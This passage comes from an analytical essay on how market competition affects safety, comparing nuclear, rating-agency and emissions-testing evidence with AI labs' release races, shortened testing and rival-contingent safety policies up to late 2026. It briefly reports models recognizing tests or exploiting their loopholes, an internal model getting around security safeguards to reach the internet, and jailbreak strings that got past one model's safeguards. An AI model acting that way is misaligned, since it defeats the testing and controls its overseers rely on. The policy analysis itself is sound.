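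Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that were not. If events such as fires fell by 30 percent at the sold reactors and 20 percent at the others, for example, only the difference of 10 percentage points would be credited to the sales. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity.

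The new owners had a strong reason to keep their reactors running. A reactor costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is running. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in $960,000 a day, so a fault that shuts it down for a month costs its owner nearly $29 million in revenue. A regulated utility could often pass much of the loss on to its customers. Maintenance that keeps a reactor running can also keep it safe, and Hausman's *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) explains that managers in a competitive wholesale market gain by avoiding safety incidents.

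This incentive does not cover every danger. A higher seawall would not have earned the Fukushima plant extra money in an ordinary year, and its owner could not have paid for all the harm from the 2011 meltdowns. No American reactor melted down during the years Hausman studied, so the results concern smaller events that may or may not predict a disaster. Some of the buyers specialized in running reactors, and their skill may explain part of the improvement.

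Event counts can also mislead when plants report their own problems. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely, but did not make them take more care. Better reporting can therefore make a plant look less safe. An AI lab that reports more incidents than its rival may just be more honest about them.

The wholesale market also offered no large prize for winning. A reactor that ran well for a year earned more, but it did not drive the others out of business or lock in their customers. Hausman's results therefore support a kind of competition that frontier labs don't currently have.

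### Operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

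The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. One more serious accident could have led the government to close every plant, including the well-run ones. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

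INPO could not always make a plant improve, and it lacked the federal regulator's power to shut one down. It had warned repeatedly about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's owner did too little until 1987, when the regulator found operators asleep on duty and ordered the reactors to shut down. INPO then pressed the company to change its leadership, and the company's senior executives soon left.

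AI labs could also come to depend on each other's safety, since a catastrophe at one might lead governments to halt them all. Inspections by rivals' engineers would go much further than the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information. But when INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching each other how to prevent faults. A lab that let a rival's engineers examine its training methods could lose its lead. A duopoly would need inspectors who work for neither lab and a regulator that could act on their findings, partly to keep the labs from colluding as carmakers did to hold back cleaner engines.

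### Inspectors who need repeat customers

Competition works differently when customers want a lenient judgment. A company that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Investors bear the loss if the rating is too generous.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings went up but became a worse guide to which companies would default. Their ratings also less closely matched the interest rates that investors demanded.

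Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have raised both its share and the ratings. When *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries, the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared. Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

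The evidence from car inspections is clearer. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Leniency saves the driver a repair bill but exposes other people to the pollution. The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not observe it directly, so differences between the cars could explain part of the result.

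Competition may also push carmakers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of emissions during real driving that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. Volkswagen's software could recognize a laboratory test and reduce the car's emissions during it. AI auditors face a similar problem when a model detects that they are testing it.

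More competitors need not lower standards. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding their own niches. An auditor known for one difficult kind of test might keep its clients even after giving them bad news, because they couldn't easily get that test elsewhere.

### Who should choose an AI lab's auditor

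If each company chooses and pays the outside auditor that the White House accord calls for, a market with many auditors could weaken audits.

Suppose an auditor charges a lab $5 million a year and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an honest but critical report makes the lab more likely to leave, writing one lowers the fees the auditor can expect to earn. The table uses invented chances of leaving, ignores interest, and assumes that one lenient report in ten is discovered.

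| Auditors the lab can choose from | Chance that the lab leaves after a critical report | Expected cost of honesty | Penalty needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| A few | 20% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Many | 60% | $30 million | $300 million |

A small auditing firm could not pay a $300 million penalty, so the threat of one would not keep it honest. A single auditor would avoid this problem, but it could become slow, expensive or careless without competition.

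An auditor's independence also depends on how many labs there are. An auditor with twenty clients of equal size loses 5 percent of its revenue if one leaves, while an auditor with two loses half. A duopoly of labs would therefore make auditors unusually dependent on each client, even if it made the labs easier to watch.

Changing who chooses and pays inspectors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with auditors who measure factories' pollution. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several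 things at once, so we can't say which mattered most. The result also may not carry over to AI, because a second inspector can check a pollution measurement, but experts may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous.

AI auditors could still compete under such a system. A public body could assign them to labs, pay them from a fee on the whole industry, and give more work to those whose findings are confirmed when others repeat the tests. Auditors would then win work by being accurate rather than by pleasing the labs.

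### When rivalry does harm

Rivalry did the most harm when a firm could hide a failure or leave others to bear the consequences. Drivers liked lenient emissions tests, and Boeing could sell more planes while pilots did not know about MCAS. Rivalry did less harm when a failure quickly cost the firm money and outsiders could punish it, as when a reactor shut down. Banks fit this pattern too, since competition seems to make them take more risk where deposit insurance is generous.

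Competition among AI companies will therefore probably do more to prevent failures that customers notice than to stop a model from helping someone else make a weapon. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses less often, as drivers prefer a lenient vehicle inspection.

None of these industries offered a prize for finishing first like the one some people expect in AI. Airbus delivered its new plane more than a year before Boeing delivered the MAX, but Boeing sold thousands of them. An airline that wins a route can lose it the next year, and a reactor owner sells power alongside its rivals indefinitely. Boeing cut corners when it had nearly $400 million at stake in its promise to Southwest and a large share of the airliner market to defend. A lab that expects the winner to control the world's most powerful technology has far more reason to cut corners.

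## What AI companies have done when rivals pressed them

Until late 2022, the companies with the best chatbots did not rush to release them. Google announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told employees that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a startup's, so it had to move more cautiously. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might replace, so as in Arrow's replacement effect, the dominant firm had little to gain from its own invention. But two of LaMDA's developers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI to release the kind of chatbot Google would not.

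Anthropic was small and had no such business to protect, but it also waited. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained that month that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The decision to launch therefore depended partly on what rivals had already released.

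According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If both accounts are right, OpenAI rushed to beat a company that had chosen to wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms can likewise launch early because each expects the other to.

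OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT but took longer with GPT-4, despite facing the same rivals. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the company spent about six months testing it and making it safer. Rushing ChatGPT was less risky because it ran on a model only slightly better than ones OpenAI already sold.

Google declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported the next month that a manager had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. The manager said more senior managers had decided to go ahead with a limited launch.

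ChatGPT barely changed the number of capable rivals Google faced, because Google had known for years that OpenAI could build strong language models. But after ChatGPT, Google thought it had more to lose by coming second, and it sped up. This is the closest the industry has come to a test of what happens when the winner's prize grows and the number of labs stays the same. The test is imperfect, because ChatGPT also showed that users would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which gave Google less reason to worry about its reputation.

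### Shorter tests

Later reports suggest that competition shortened testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's models now had days instead of months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder describes OpenAI's updated process as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

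Automation could make up for some of the lost time. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a fault. They have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months and an 11 percent chance in one week. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the chance of finding it in a week rises to 69 percent. But automated tests help less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize a test or exploit loopholes in it. A lab now needs more testing to be as confident as it was in 2022.

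### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated policies in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Each of the three leading labs has, at some point, made some of the protections in its policy depend on what other developers do.

Under the April 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause appears to remain in force, because OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how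 the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The argument for such a clause is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second model with weak safeguards adds little danger. The argument is much weaker when a model might cause a disaster by itself, because each unsafe model adds another risk. A lab with more rivals is also more likely to have a careless one, in which case the clause would let it relax its own rules.

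Google used similar reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). It recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some developers adopted them, and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did. Google has revised the framework twice since, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

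Anthropic made the biggest change. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had. A footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer was creating a serious risk without equivalent protections, but the general rule did not depend on what rivals did.

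In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

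Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless. GovAI, a research institute, also reacted negatively at first, but its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

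The new policy replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Most apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
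| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is level with a rival whose safety is weak or uncertain | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

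The last row describes a close race against a possibly careless rival, where theory predicts the most danger. Anthropic is free to pause then, but it hasn't promised to. The second row is more encouraging, because rivals that become more careful can expect Anthropic to do the same. OpenAI's clause covers only the opposite case, allowing OpenAI to be less careful when a rival is careless. Anthropic's second promise is also more likely to apply in a duopoly, since it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival.

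Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026, and its commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. The first promise also requires showing that no rival will soon have a similar model, which would be hard because Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied.

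### Launches and pauses in autumn 2026

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper models within hours of each other, days after their leaders had called for slower development. The launches are weak evidence that either company skipped tests, though the timing looks like a race. Nolan reports that neither launch was a major step up in capability. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. Anthropic also gave the model safeguards it had previously reserved for a more advanced one.

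Some of the overlap could be chance. If two labs each launched ten models a year on random working days, they would share at least one launch day in about a third of years.

The labs also slowed down at times that autumn. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of the month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

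On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

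In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it paused anyway in November. A company can be more or less cautious than its written policy. Without a binding rule, Anthropic could resume training before it is ready.

The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives six weeks after one otherwise equal rival has a 47 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. If the contest is twice as decisive, the chance falls to 44 percent. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. But rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so we can't attribute the rise to the pause.

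Withholding a model from customers also does not stop a lab from using it internally. The leading labs all have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they can use these to help build the next generation. Keeping a model private protects the public from misuse, but it can let the lab race its rivals without the public knowing. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a lab finished such a model every six months, it could use its newest model for this research 92 percent of the time with a 14-day wait, and about half the time with a 90-day wait.

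Amodei admits that a lab can best set an example for others from first place, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that a company can set an example from second place. The release of ChatGPT supports Mowshowitz, since news of Anthropic's chatbot was enough to help prompt it. The pauses of 2026 fit Amodei's view better, although OpenAI paused before Anthropic did, and after an incident of its own.

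### Staff who left

Safety staff have sometimes left because they thought their employer was moving too fast. In May 2024, days after the GPT-4o launch, Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety research, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

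In 2026 Anthropic lost people for similar reasons. Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its November stock market debut. Some argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. On the day of the debut, Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters. Amodei's proposed waiting period responds to some of these concerns, though he still defends building frontier models.

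People who resign have seen decisions that outsiders have not, so their warnings should be taken seriously. But counting resignations is a bad way to compare labs. A lab that hires many people who care about safety has more people who might resign over it, and employees who stay because they are satisfied rarely say so publicly.

A safety researcher's resignation puts more pressure on a lab when there are rival labs to join. Leike could take his skills to a competitor, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep people like him. If there were only one frontier lab, its safety researchers could still leave and speak publicly, but they would have no other frontier lab where they could continue the same work.

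### Different results in the same market

Labs facing the same competitors have performed differently on safety, so market structure alone doesn't determine it. In 2023, the same strings of text often got past the safeguards of Google's PaLM 2 but rarely got past those of Anthropic's Claude 2. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse.

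Competition could still explain some of this variation, because labs in the same market hold different positions. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that weaker teams take more risks. But Google and Anthropic both trailed OpenAI in 2023, so being behind can't by itself explain the gap between those two companies' models. Training and the effort a company puts into each model probably matter too.

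These tests measured only how models respond to people who want to misuse them. They provide little evidence about whether a model would get around its own developer's restrictions, as an internal OpenAI model did in 2026.

### Why the effect of competition is hard to isolate

The labs behaved differently in 2026 than in 2022, but the market was not the only thing that had changed. xAI and Meta had joined the competition to build the best model. Models had also become far more capable and therefore more dangerous, California and the European Union had adopted rules for frontier developers, and people had held street protests about AI safety.

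Any of these changes could explain a particular decision. Google may have restricted Gemini 4 Argon because the model was more dangerous than earlier ones, because governments and the public were paying attention, or because its other businesses let it give up some sales. Even a company's own explanation may not separate the causes. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its promise to pause.

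Competition and capability also affect each other. Better models attract new competitors and make winning more valuable, while more competition brings better models sooner. Comparing years with many labs to years with few would therefore not separate the effect of competition from the effect of capability.

If labs disclosed how long they tested every model, researchers could compare similar models from the same lab, some launched when a rival was about to release and others when none was. If the lab tested for 30 days without that pressure and 20 days with it, the 10-day difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the pressure shortened testing. The comparison would not show how careful a lab would be with no rivals at all, because every lab so far has had rivals.
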